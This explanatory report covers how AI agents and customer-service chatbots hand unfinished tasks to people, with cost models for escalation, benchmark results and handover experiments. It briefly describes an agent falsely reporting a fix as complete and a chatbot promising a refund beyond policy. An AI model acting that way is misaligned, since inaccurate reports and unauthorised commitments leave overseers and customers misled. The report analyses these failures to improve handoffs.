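# Escalation from AI agents and chatbots to humans partway through a task

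## What a mid-task handoff is and what the person receiving it must do

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in several steps. It takes a request, operates other software to look things up or change them, and uses the results to choose its next step. Many customer-service chatbots now work this way too. These programs often stop before the task is done, and a person has to finish it. A handoff is the transfer of an unfinished task from an AI system to a person, called the receiver. The handoff is an escalation if the system starts it, either by its own judgement or because a rule requires it. A user taking the mouse back from an agent is a handoff but not an escalation.

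Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that an order arrived damaged. The chatbot verifies the customer's identity, orders a replacement and also promises a refund, which company policy may not allow. It then calls the software that issues refunds, but the call fails and the case goes to an employee. By then the identity check is done, the replacement is on order, and the customer expects a refund that nobody with authority approved.

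### Three forms of handoff

The damaged order is an example of the most familiar kind of handoff, in which a chatbot passes a customer to an employee. The customer is the only person who saw the whole exchange. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large deployment of this kind on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. In August 2024, an AI system there handled standardized requests, less than a tenth of all chats. A designated worker supervised each of those chats and had to complete it if the system could not.

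An agent can also return work to its own user. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) gives the example of a user building a worksheet generator that loses line breaks, both on screen and in the PDF it produces. The user asks a coding agent to fix this and goes to a meeting. After an hour the agent reports success, although it has repaired only the on-screen preview. The user knew the goal better than anyone when the task began, but may no longer remember it fully and doesn't know what has happened since. Hapuarachchi and Edwards distinguish keeping the agent's process running and finding the right piece of work again from what they call context recovery, which means reconstructing the goal, the relevant change and a sensible next action. They argue that existing tools leave context recovery unsolved. They have no user data yet and describe the problem from their own experience.

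The last form is AI intake, where a system gathers information and passes the case to a professional. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE takes a patient's history under instructions to give no individual medical advice, and a physician then reviews and edits the resulting note. The handoff comes at a planned point in every case, rather than after something goes wrong, but the physician still wasn't part of the conversation. In a few consultations the chatbot may have given individual advice anyway, and then the physician, like the shop's employee, needs to know what the other person has already been told.

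### What the receiver has to find out

For the damaged order, five things matter.

| What the receiver must learn | In the damaged-order case | What a gap can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The customer wants an undamaged item and now expects money back too | The employee settles the wrong request |
| Actions taken | Identity verified, replacement ordered | A second identity check, or a second replacement |
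| Promises made | A refund, possibly against policy | The employee contradicts the shop's own word without knowing it |
| What is pending | The replacement order; the refund, whose status the employee must check | A double payment, or no payment and no explanation |
| Why the chatbot stopped | The refund tool failed | The employee cannot tell a technical fault from a refusal |

Published lists of what to hand over with a case overlap heavily with this one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a minimal package: the original goal verbatim, a summary of progress and failed attempts, the reason for escalating, the saved state from which the agent could resume, and suggested next steps. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* adds the transcript, the account history and any policy flags. Neither list has an entry for promises. A promise to a customer is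 easy to lose because it changes no database. The replacement shows up in the order system, but the refund promise exists only in the chat. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), which tests language models as the receivers, does list commitments separately, alongside facts, prior actions and remaining work.

The reason given for stopping can also mislead, even when it is true. "Refund tool failed" may prompt the employee to try the tool again. The more important question is whether the shop owed the refund at all, and the error message has no bearing on that.

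### From trigger to return

A handoff begins when something causes the AI system to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names stagnation, uncertainty and the limits of the system's capability. *OpenGCUA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a user's own computer, mentions practical causes such as expired login sessions and missing permissions. On Taobao, an algorithm flagged chats when the issue was beyond the AI system or the customer had expressed frustration, and workers could also step in unprompted. A customer may also ask for a person. The usual mistake is escalating too late. In the damaged-order case, the tool error triggers the escalation, but it should have happened one step earlier, before the promise. Wang and colleagues found that workers put less effort into chats that the algorithm escalated over customer frustration, and they link this partly to how late those chats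 reached the workers. Escalating too readily is also a problem, because every needless escalation takes up an employee's time.

**Routing.** The case then has to reach someone who is able and allowed to deal with it. An exception to refund policy may need a supervisor, so a customer sent to the next free employee may have to be transferred again. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats this as a capacity problem, in which requests that the chatbot could not resolve compete for the same limited staff across several queues. There can also be a gap during the transfer when the chatbot has finished and no employee is responsible yet. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for work shared between people and agents, addresses this in its shift-change example, where tasks move to a new person only once that person has accepted them.

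While the case waits in a queue, the warehouse may dispatch the replacement, and the customer may give up or open a second chat. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, a study of 22 agent systems, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) point to a related difficulty when users take control: designers must decide whether an action already under way should abort, run to the end of its step or roll back. Where an agent needs only one answer, the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol* lets it ask a question with a default that applies if nobody replies in time. This keeps work moving, but it would be a bad idea for the refund, because silence would count as approval.

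Sometimes the person taking over doesn't get to read the earlier conversation first. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE talked with patients before their clinic visits, but physicians reviewed the transcript before the visit in only 73% of the cases for which they completed a survey. In customer service, the record may not arrive. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) distinguishes a cold transfer, which restarts the service process, from a smoother and more personal warm transfer, which it says chatbots typically can't provide. That looks dated as a claim about the technology. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, cite product documentation in which Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and variables, Intercom's Fin can add a generated summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the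 whole email thread.

An employee can receive a handoff without understanding it, and Zhu and colleagues point out that none of this documentation covers a check for that. They propose testing understanding by having the receiving group explain the scope of the work, apply the relevant knowledge and identify open questions. They also say that checks should be proportionate, so a formal test would not be needed for every damaged order. A summary can also be wrong in emphasis. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines that problem between language models. A reviewer with the full policy record identifies a blocker, a second step writes the handoff, and an executor must choose an action without seeing the full record. An employee is in the executor's position when they read "refund pending" but the accurate status is "refund promised, not authorised".

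The person's first action after a handoff is risky if it relies on a guess about the current state. If a refund call that appeared to fail did move the money, a retry pays the customer twice. To reduce this kind of risk, Hapuarachchi and Edwards designed their tool to paste a drafted instruction into the agent's terminal without submitting it, because the terminal might by then be showing a login or an approval prompt.

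**Completion.** The damaged order is finished when the replacement has arrived and the shop has either paid the refund or explained why it won't, not when the chat closes. A closed chat is weak evidence that the issue is settled. Alibaba tracks whether a customer comes back about the same issue within seven days, and Wang and colleagues report that this happened after 43% of all the chats in their study, including those that people handled from start to finish.

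The employee who receives the handoff may hand the remaining work back, for instance by letting the chatbot track the delivery. A saved state lets the chatbot resume without starting over, but that state predates the employee's work. If the employee has declined the refund and the chatbot resumes from a record in which it is still owed, the chatbot may well try to pay it. The handoff back to the chatbot must therefore include an account of what changed.

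### Reconstruction cost, awareness and readiness

Reconstruction cost is the time and effort a receiver spends working out the state of the task, plus any errors they make in doing so. For the damaged order, it includes the time spent scrolling through the chat, the call to the warehouse, and the second replacement if the employee doesn't notice the first. For coding agents that take over from one another, *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) defines a narrower quantity, the extra effort an insufficient handoff causes the successor. This is easier to measure, since one can hold the half-finished work fixed and vary only the notes that come with it. But it leaves out the time and effort of reading even a good summary, which matter to an employee with a queue of customers.

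Reconstruction should produce situation awareness. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who defines it as perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An employee who sees "replacement ordered" and "refund failed" has perceived what is present. Understanding means realising that the two together may exceed what policy allows. Projecting means foreseeing that the customer will look for the money on a bank statement and write again when it isn't there.

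A person is out of the loop when they have not followed an automated process and so lack this awareness when it stops. Merat and colleagues define the term more exactly for driving. A driver is in the loop when controlling the car and monitoring the situation, on the loop when monitoring without controlling, and out of the loop when not monitoring, even if the driver has physical control. They treat these as levels along a continuum. The last level also applies to the damaged order, where an employee who accepts the chat and starts typing before reading it has full control but is still out of the loop.

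Readiness is the receiver's ability to take over competently at the moment of the handoff, which requires more than being available. Merat and colleagues describe a driver being receptive to a request to take over, which can mean little more than being awake and able to notice the alert. The employee whose screen shows a green dot is receptive in that sense. To be ready for this case, the employee must also understand what was promised, have attention to spare from other open chats, and have either the authority to decide on the refund or a quick way to reach someone who does.

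Resumption lag is the time between returning to an interrupted task and taking the first useful action on it. A greeting typed after two seconds doesn't count, because it does nothing to fix the problem with the damaged order. In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) proposed that people resume more easily if they prepare during the interruption lag, the short interval between learning about an interruption and turning to it. A supervisor about to leave the chat for another customer could use those seconds to note "replacement ordered, refund under discussion".

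### Receivers who watched and receivers who did not

Strictly speaking, resumption lag applies only to someone who has worked on the task before. An employee who gets the damaged order from a queue is new to it and must work out the situation from the record, but at least knows that they don't yet understand it.

A supervisor of the Taobao kind, who looked in on the chat between other conversations, starts with a partial picture. This often helps, but if the last glance came just after the chatbot ordered the replacement, the supervisor remembers a routine case that was going well and may not think to look for a promise made two messages later. This supervisor most needs an account of what changed since they last looked. In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly call for software used by people who check on an agent only now and then to make critical differences, such as a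 blocked task, clear to users who did not see the change happen. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system for such users that signals the agent's state while it works in the background and offers summaries and a replay when they return.

Requiring a person to supervise an agent does not guarantee that they will pay attention. Feng and colleagues note that users may become complacent or distracted when an agent requires their direct supervision on sensitive websites.

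Driving automation is the usual comparison for these handoffs because a person does less and less of the work but must take over when the machine reaches its limits. Older research on pilots and control rooms examines the same arrangement, but drivers are ordinary people without professional training. Their control and monitoring are also fairly easy to observe through the hands, pedals and eyes, so researchers have been able to run many takeover experiments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the wider automation literature to AI agents, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", by which the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. The comparison with driving is inexact in places. A driver may have seconds and can see the road, whereas the shop's employee may have minutes and a written record but cannot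 see the refund promise at a glance. The employee also takes over with a customer who may already be angry.

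## When an agent should hand over: the cost model and tests of language models

Before each step, an AI agent can go ahead or leave the decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) treats this choice as a comparison of expected costs. The agent makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a lender will approve a loan, and is right with probability p. Acting on a correct prediction costs nothing, while acting on a wrong one costs the person who delegated the task c_w. Escalating costs that person c_l, the labour of deciding, which is assumed to be less than c_w. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_w, so the agent should escalate when that exceeds c_l, that is, when p is below 1 − c_l/c_w.

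In the damaged-order example, suppose the chatbot is about to issue the refund. A wrong refund costs the shop $40 and an employee's decision costs $6 in working time, so the threshold is 1 − 6/40, or 0.85. If the chatbot is 80% likely to be right, acting has an expected loss of $8, so it should hand the decision to an employee for $6.

This assumes that the employee can decide at once. That's reasonable for a single prediction, where the employee has no earlier work to catch up on. This report extends the paper's model to handoffs partway through a task by adding the reconstruction cost, r, to the cost of escalating. The agent should then escalate when (1 − p) × c_w exceeds c_l + r. If the employee spends $4 of working time finding out what the chatbot did and promised, the threshold falls to 1 − 10/40, or 0.75, and the chatbot that is 80% likely to be right should go ahead.

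Employees also make mistakes. If they err 5% of the time and each error costs $40 too, escalating adds $2 to the expected cost.

| What the cost of escalating includes | Expected cost | Escalate when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | $6 | 0.85 |
| Labour and reconstruction | $10 | 0.75 |
| Labour, reconstruction and a 5% chance of receiver error | $12 | 0.70 |

At the lower threshold, a chatbot with a p of 0.72 should issue the refund itself, but only because the employee would take so long to catch up. If a better handoff summary cut r to $1, the threshold would rise back to about 0.78 and the case should go to the employee. A good summary therefore saves employees time and also changes which cases they should receive.

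At higher stakes, the receiver's accuracy matters more than their time. If a wrong decision costs $400 and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to about 0.93, close to the employee's 95% accuracy. A misleading summary that doubles the employee's error rate then costs much more than the $4 of reading time.

The arithmetic leaves out some costs. A wrong refund may come back to an employee, who then has to reconstruct the case. If the $40 doesn't already cover that work, r belongs on both sides of the comparison and the threshold in the second row is about 0.77. A customer's irritation at being passed on would be another cost of escalating. Experiments are needed to find out how large r is for real users.

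### Why waiting can be expensive

The value of r need not stay at $4 throughout a task, because every step gives the receiver more to read. Failed attempts leave traces that the receiver has to rule out, and steps such as ordering a replacement or promising a refund limit what the receiver can do next. But a higher r lowers the threshold, so the longer an agent carries on, the stronger the case for letting it carry on. A sensible policy therefore has to include the later rise in r in the early decision about whether to hand over.

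A step lowers c_l if it saves the employee more work than it adds. For example, once the chatbot has verified the customer's identity, the employee doesn't have to.

Optimal stopping is the mathematics of such choices. At each step, the decision-maker can stop at a known cost or pay for another observation. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies it to a small language model that can pass its work to a stronger model, not to a person, while it is still writing an answer. The system keeps a running estimate, b, of the chance that the small model's finished answer will be correct. If a wrong answer costs L and the stronger model is right with probability q, escalating costs a fixed amount, γ, plus an expected loss of (1 − q)L. At the last step, the small model should therefore escalate when b is below q − γ/L. The shop's figures (q = 0.95, γ = $10, L = $40) again give a threshold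 of 0.70.

Before the last step, an agent can benefit from waiting, because the next observation may make escalation unnecessary. Shaikh simulated this with low-cost steps and a fixed escalation cost. A simple rule that compared escalating now only with finishing alone escalated 62% of queries at the first step and reached 93.4% accuracy. The full solution, which also considered waiting, escalated only 40% of queries and reached 96.0% accuracy at a lower cost. Its threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, where it jumped to 0.75.

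That result favours waiting only if γ stays the same. Shaikh says γ should include the text the stronger model has to re-read, but the formula keeps γ constant. When the receiver is a human, γ includes the reconstruction cost r, which can rise with waiting. Suppose the chatbot is 70% likely to be right, and r is $1 now but will be $4 after one more step. Handing over now costs $9 ($6 of labour, $1 of reconstruction and $2 of expected error), while acting now costs $12. The chatbot could also run a check first, such as looking up the refund policy.

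- If the check settles whether the chatbot is right, the expected cost is $3.60, which is a 30% chance of a $12 handoff.
- If the check settles nothing, both handing over and acting now cost $12.
- The check is therefore worth running only if it has more than about a 36% chance of settling the matter.

If r had stayed at $1, any chance at all would have justified a free check. So the argument for stopping early is strongest when the agent is unlikely to learn anything from its next step, as when a chatbot retries a failed tool for the third time. It is much weaker when one question to the customer would decide the case.

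Field data from Alibaba are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues found that human intervention was much less effective once customers had become frustrated. Those chats ran longer and had worse service quality on both objective and subjective measures. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, before the algorithm escalated, they resolved issues effectively and partly restored the customer's mood. But chats that frustrate customers may be harder from the start, so these results don't isolate the effect of timing.

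Harder cases also raise the receiver's error rate. Shaikh also ran a small test with real models on 257 programming tasks, using a fixed threshold, so it did not test the value of waiting. The stronger model solved 81% of all the tasks, but only 54 of the 97 that the smaller model had failed. Employees probably also make more errors on the cases escalated to them, since those are disproportionately difficult. If the shop's employee errs on 20% of escalated cases, the threshold drops from 0.70 to 0.55.

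### What language models do with the choice

All of this assumes that the agent's estimate of p is reasonably accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if an agent overestimates p by a constant amount, its effective threshold falls by the same amount. For example, if the right threshold is 0.85 and the agent overestimates p by 0.10, it acts whenever its true chance of being right is above 0.75.

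Eight models predicted recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model first made its prediction. In a second message, it saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. A fifth set, ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served only as a robustness check, and the models tested on it escalated at least 68% of the time.

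In the main runs, the prompt also contained a hint of known accuracy, for instance that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. Varying the hint's accuracy showed how often each model escalated at each level. The paper summarizes this as an implicit threshold, the accuracy at which a fitted line puts the model's escalation rate at 50%.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
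| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A value above 100% means the fitted line stays above one half even for a perfect hint. Neither a model's size nor its family predicts its threshold. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalates far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Most of these models are small or mid-sized, and newer ones may well behave differently.

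None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts stated no costs. If an error costs twice as much as a person's labour, the right threshold is 50%, which is close to GPT-5-mini's. If an error costs ten times as much, the right threshold is 90%, which is close to GPT-5-nano's. A company that swaps one model for another may unintentionally change its escalation policy.

To estimate the models' confidence in their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and looked up which hint accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual averages ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average (80% estimated, 78% actual), but its estimates in individual conditions ranged from 38 points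 too low to 27 points too high. The researchers inferred confidence from behaviour instead of asking the models for it, and some of the escalation curves were noisy, but noise alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

The tests of attempted remedies used a cost ratio of four, which puts the right threshold at 75%. The table shows how often two models made the choice the cost rule prescribes.

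| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help the Qwen model overall, since its predictions improved but it also escalated less. The reasoning runs used only 50 scenarios per condition, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gain from combining the two is large enough to take seriously.

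Fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples, did much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy off the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. It then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film ratings, which were not in its training examples. However, the prompt supplied p, so the model only had to learn the arithmetic. When the researchers removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84% across all cost ratios. At the ratio of four, where the exact value of p matters most, its score fell to between 48% and 68%. Customer-service agents nearly always work without such a hint, for example when deciding on a refund.

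### Predicting the transfer from the conversation

An older approach is to detect from the conversation, without using p, when a person should take over. For *Time to Transfer* (2020), Liu, Gao and colleagues collected 7,500 Taobao chats about clothing and make-up, and annotators marked every message as normal or transferable. A message counted as transferable if the customer asked for a person, showed negative emotion or had received an unsatisfactory answer, and sometimes if either side was repeating itself. Just under a fifth of the messages were marked as transferable.

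Their model, a neural network called DAMI, encoded how difficult each message was, using features such as length and rare words, and added a score for emotion. It also compared each message with the earlier ones to catch repetition, since a customer who repeats a question has probably not had an answer. On F1, a score that balances false alarms against misses, DAMI reached 67 on the clothing chats and 69 on the make-up chats, while the best competing method reached 62 on each.

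F1 gives no credit for a transfer one message early. Liu and colleagues thought this too strict and proposed a score that falls gradually as the transfer gets further from the right message. If the right moment is the sixth message and the model picks the fifth, F1 is 0, but the new score is 0.61, 0.88 or 0.95, depending on the tolerance chosen. Another setting penalizes late transfers more than early ones. With that setting at 0.5 and the strictest tolerance, a transfer one message early scores 0.72 and one message late scores 0.37. The score is a rough version of the cost model, in which one number expresses how a company weighs customers' patience against employees' time.

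The score is flawed because it checks each predicted transfer against the nearest correct one and ignores correct ones that the model missed. One chat in the paper has transferable messages at positions 7, 9 and 12. A model that flagged only the twelfth, where the customer asks whether any human is there, would get a perfect score despite being five messages late. Only 7% of the chats needed no transfer, so the data provide little evidence of how often such a model would interrupt conversations that were going fine.

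Liu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, went on to predict transfers and customer satisfaction together, partly because chats with later transfer points tended to have lower ratings. Those points mark where annotators thought a transfer was due, so the pattern links trouble near the end of a chat to a poor rating but doesn't show that a late transfer causes one.

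### Service-agent benchmarks with a transfer action

The usual tests of customer-service agents are tau-bench and its successors. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, describes the set-up. A language model plays a customer with a goal, and the agent has to resolve the request by talking to the customer and using software tools while following a written policy. In the telecom part of *τ²-Bench* (2025), one of the tools transfers the customer to a human agent. Under the policy, the agent should first try its best to resolve the request, and may transfer the customer if and only if the request is outside what it can do.

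An agent can break this rule by transferring needlessly or by failing to transfer when it should. The standard benchmark score marks a whole run as a success or a failure, so it doesn't show which mistake caused a failure. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers, has a judge tag every error in the failed runs, including needless transfers to a human. But its comparison between models groups errors into broader categories, so it doesn't show how often each model transfers needlessly. This family of tests seems to offer no good public figures for how often current models make either mistake.

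Even with such rates, readers would have to trust that the benchmark correctly identifies which transfers were right. *J-tau* reports that tau-bench still contains invalid tasks, some of them unsolvable, and that its method of combining scores overestimates some models. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites audits in which small ambiguities in the policy changed whether a run counted as a success. Transfers seem especially likely to be scored wrongly, since handing over an unsolvable task is arguably correct.

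The right decision can be debatable, as in a telecom case from *XYEval* (2026), a study of agents that give in to bad advice from users. A customer whose picture messages don't work asks for a human, but the agent first insists on more troubleshooting. The customer resets one setting, changes two others, reports that nothing has helped and demands a transfer. The agent complies, which *XYEval* presents as a concession to a persistent user. Under *τ²-Bench*'s rule, the transfer is needless if the agent could still have fixed the problem. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), by contrast, counts an ignored request for a handoff as a failure to meet the customer's need. These last two benchmarks could mark the same refusal in opposite ways, and the second seems closer to what most customers would think.

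*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* also warns against judging an agent by its error rate alone, because an agent can make fewer false statements by answering less and handing off more. A fair test has to catch both unnecessary handoffs and missed ones. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into small programs of yes-or-no checks, tests for both. One check determines whether the conversation warranted an escalation, another determines whether the agent's last reply escalated, and the agent passes only if the two results match. Opening a ticket for a human specialist counts as escalating, but giving the customer a phone number doesn't.

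*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests asking for help rather than handing over, but its single score penalises both needless questions and missed obstacles. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a real obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacles that the agent asks about. An agent that asks 50 questions to cover three obstacles has perfect recall but only 6% precision, which gives a combined score of 0.11. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to the cost model. It gives the agent four possible actions, including escalating and abstaining, and weights escalation errors by their cost.

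Developers have published some figures for their own systems. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports handoff precision and recall above 90% for an agent that triages customers in a regulated business. If 100 of 1,000 customers need a person, an agent with 90% precision and recall would transfer ten customers needlessly and fail to transfer ten who need a person. In a service for people in distress, those ten who aren't transferred could be badly hurt.

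Counting transfers can also mislead. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) compared an old and a new version of a deployed assistant in an online experiment with about 2,700 users. Replies that routed a user to a person at the user's request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and replies that offered a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The share of actual handoffs changed little, from 8.56% to 8.20%. The paper takes this as evidence that the new version wasn't preventing users who needed a person from reaching one. It is some evidence, but a steady share doesn't show that the same kinds of users reached a person.

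Some deployed systems don't let the model decide when to hand over. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service workflow in which the language model can propose a handoff, but fixed rules decide, using a record of how often the system has already asked for clarification and whether the customer has requested a person. Fixed rules make the policy predictable and easy to audit, unlike a model's implicit threshold, but the paper doesn't show that the thresholds in the rules are good ones. Wu and colleagues say they have not yet comprehensively labelled whether the system chose the right action, and their session score requires every turn to be correct, so it doesn't measure handoff decisions separately.

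The largest omission in these benchmarks is the receiver. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), the simulated customer marks a transfer with a special code. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, instructs its simulated caller not to stay on the line or try to speak to the live agent once a transfer is under way. Nobody takes over the case in either test, so an agent that transfers the damaged order with a clear account of the promised refund does no better than one that passes on nothing. *HiL-Bench* simulates a person, but that person answers every relevant question correctly, never needs to catch up, and leaves the task with the agent. These tests can show whether an agent escalated when a rule required it, but they don't measure r or the receiver's error rate, both of which are needed to judge whether the rule put the cost model's threshold in the right place.

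## Experiments on operators who take over a conversation

Several research groups in Japan study operators who join a conversation that another person or a machine began and have to keep it going. These groups have come close to measuring how much effort operators need to work out what has already been said, and how often they make mistakes.

### What operators wrote for each other

In *Data Collection for Empirically Determining the Necessary Information for Smooth Handover* (Yamashita and Higashinaka, 2022), two pairs of operators talked to 20 users over video. Each user had three ten-minute conversations, and the operators in a pair swapped users about every two minutes, which gave 60 conversations and 240 switches. The operators spoke through an avatar and voice-changing software, and the users didn't know about the swaps. The operators chatted about the user's favourite things in one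 task, advised on a trip to Slovenia in another, and tried to sell one of three vacuum cleaners in the third.

The operators also swapped handwritten notes at each switch. The researchers did not tell them what to write, because they wanted to see which formats the operators would develop through practice. The early notes had little structure, but two formats had become common by the end.

In one format, paired turns, the operators wrote their own remarks on one side of the page and the user's on the other, and drew arrows from each remark to its response. The researchers counted 158 groups of linked remarks. Only 50 were simple pairs such as a question and its answer. The rest included comments, follow-ups or longer chains, so the operators were recording much of what their own side had said. This mattered because the next operator had to sound like the same person. In a chat about chocolate,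 one operator called it delicious and the next, talking to the same user, claimed not to like sweets.

The other format was key-value pairs, or labels with answers beside them, such as "length of stay: four days and three nights" or "budget: within 50,000 yen". These appeared in the travel and sales notes, where the operator knew in advance which facts to collect.

In the damaged-order case, the paired turns might read "item arrived broken → replacement ordered" and "wants money back too → refund promised → asks when". The key-value pairs might be these:

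| Item | State |
|---|---|
| Identity | Verified |
| Replacement | Ordered |
| Refund | Tool failed, payment unconfirmed |
| Refund allowed by policy? | |

The two formats complement each other. The empty cell in the list lets the employee see at a glance that nobody has checked the policy, but the list omits the chatbot's promise to the customer. A shop could add a line for promises, but only if someone thought of it beforehand. Paired turns include the promise without that planning, because the chatbot made it in reply to the customer.

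Even with notes, operators found the first few seconds after a switch hard. One said she read only the last line of the note, spoke, and then went back to the rest. Another looked at his note, still didn't know what to say, and pretended the connection was bad so that the user would repeat themselves. Apologies for a poor connection and fillers such as "I see" were significantly more common in the ten seconds after a switch than at other times. An employee in a text chat has a little more time, but also needs something to answer right away and enough history to avoid mistakes later.

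The operators rated the usefulness of each other's notes at around six out of seven in all three tasks. However, they found the travel conversations the hardest to conduct and the sales conversations the hardest to share smoothly. This is discouraging for customer service, which is much more like those two tasks than like a chat about music.

This study shows what four people came to prefer. Every conversation in it had notes and the formats weren't assigned, so it can't show that either format improved the conversations. Longer notes correlated with higher ratings from the receiving operator (0.36) and more trust from the user (0.42), but an easy conversation with a talkative user could produce both a long note and a good rating.

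The same two researchers (山下 and 東中 in Japanese script) distinguish the formats more sharply in a later journal version, *オペレータが交換したメモの分析に基づく円滑な対話の引継ぎに有用な情報の明確化* (2025). They conclude that sequences of related turns, such as a question, its answer and an acknowledgement, work well for casual chat, and that key-value pairs are more suitable for conversations with a task. For the damaged order, it would be risky for a shop to take this as advice to use key-value pairs alone.

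### Seven versions of the same record

*Optimal Summaries for Enabling a Smooth Handover in Chat-Oriented Dialogue* (Yamashita and Higashinaka, 2022) compared formats directly. The researchers took 20 casual text chats between two people and cut each one at an earlier and a later point, which gave them 40 unfinished conversations of 9 to 17 messages. They prepared seven versions of the record for each conversation and recruited a separate pair of crowd-workers for each of the 280 combinations.

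One member of the pair, the partner, read the whole conversation. The other, the receiver, read one of the seven versions. They had three minutes to read. The receiver then wrote the next message, and the two took turns until they had added 20 messages. Each pair did this twice, which produced 560 conversations, 80 for each version.

Each version shortened the record differently. An abstractive summary restates the conversation in new words, while an extractive summary copies messages from it unchanged. The keyword version listed the proper nouns and added the last message. Afterwards, the partner and the receiver each rated the receiver's messages on a five-point scale.

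| What the receiver read | Average length (Japanese characters) | Fit with the context, rated by partner | Fit with the context, rated by receiver | Consistency, rated by partner | Error labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive summary | 47 | 4.19 | 4.39 | 4.24 | 59 |
| Abstractive summary and last message | 89 | 4.54 | 4.41 | 4.40 | 7 |
| Keywords and last message | 76 | 4.29 | 4.45 | 4.16 | 39 |
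| Last message | 45 | 4.34 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 6 |
| Last three messages | 131 | 4.54 | 4.46 | 4.41 | 23 |
| Last five messages | 210 | 4.66 | 4.44 | 4.64 | 9 |
| Full history | 486 | 4.66 | 4.45 | 4.38 | 12 |

The partners' ratings slightly favoured the last five messages. The researchers compared that version with the two weakest and found two significant differences. It scored higher than the abstractive summary on fit with the context, and higher than the keywords on consistency. All the averages were above four out of five, so even the worst version usually led to an acceptable conversation.

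The receivers' own ratings did not differ significantly on any question. Receivers who had only an abstractive summary rated how well their messages fitted the context about the same as receivers who had the last five messages (4.39 against 4.44), but their partners' ratings showed a larger gap (4.19 against 4.66). People who lack part of the context may not realize it, so employees could tell a company that asks them that a handoff summary is good enough when it is not.

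The error labels suggest a much larger difference between versions than the ratings do, but they come from a small sample. The researchers took ten conversations for each version and had 30 annotators read the receivers' 700 messages. At least half of the annotators found 35 of those messages at least slightly uncomfortable. Five other people then labelled what was wrong with the 35 and could each give more than one label. They produced 155 labels, or between four and five per message. The 59 labels for the abstractive summary therefore probably describe about a dozen bad messages out of 100, and the 7 labels for the version with the last message added probably describe one or two.

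A gap of that size is probably real, though the bad messages could have clustered in a few conversations. The differences between 7, 9 and 12 labels are too small to be informative. There is also no obvious reason why receivers should do worse with the last three messages (23 labels) than with the last one (6) or the last five (9), which is another sign that the counts are noisy.

When receivers saw only the abstractive summary, 16 labels were for repetition, 16 for ignoring what the partner expected in reply, and eight for awkward changes of topic. These errors make sense, because a receiver who knows what the conversation was about but not what the partner has just said has to guess how to continue. When the last message was added, labels for repetition fell to zero and labels for ignored expectations fell to three.

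Keywords did badly even though they came with the last message. The researchers think receivers couldn't tell how the words had been used in the conversation. The keyword "refund" would have the same problem in the damaged-order case, since it could mean that the customer asked for a refund, was promised one, or has already received one.

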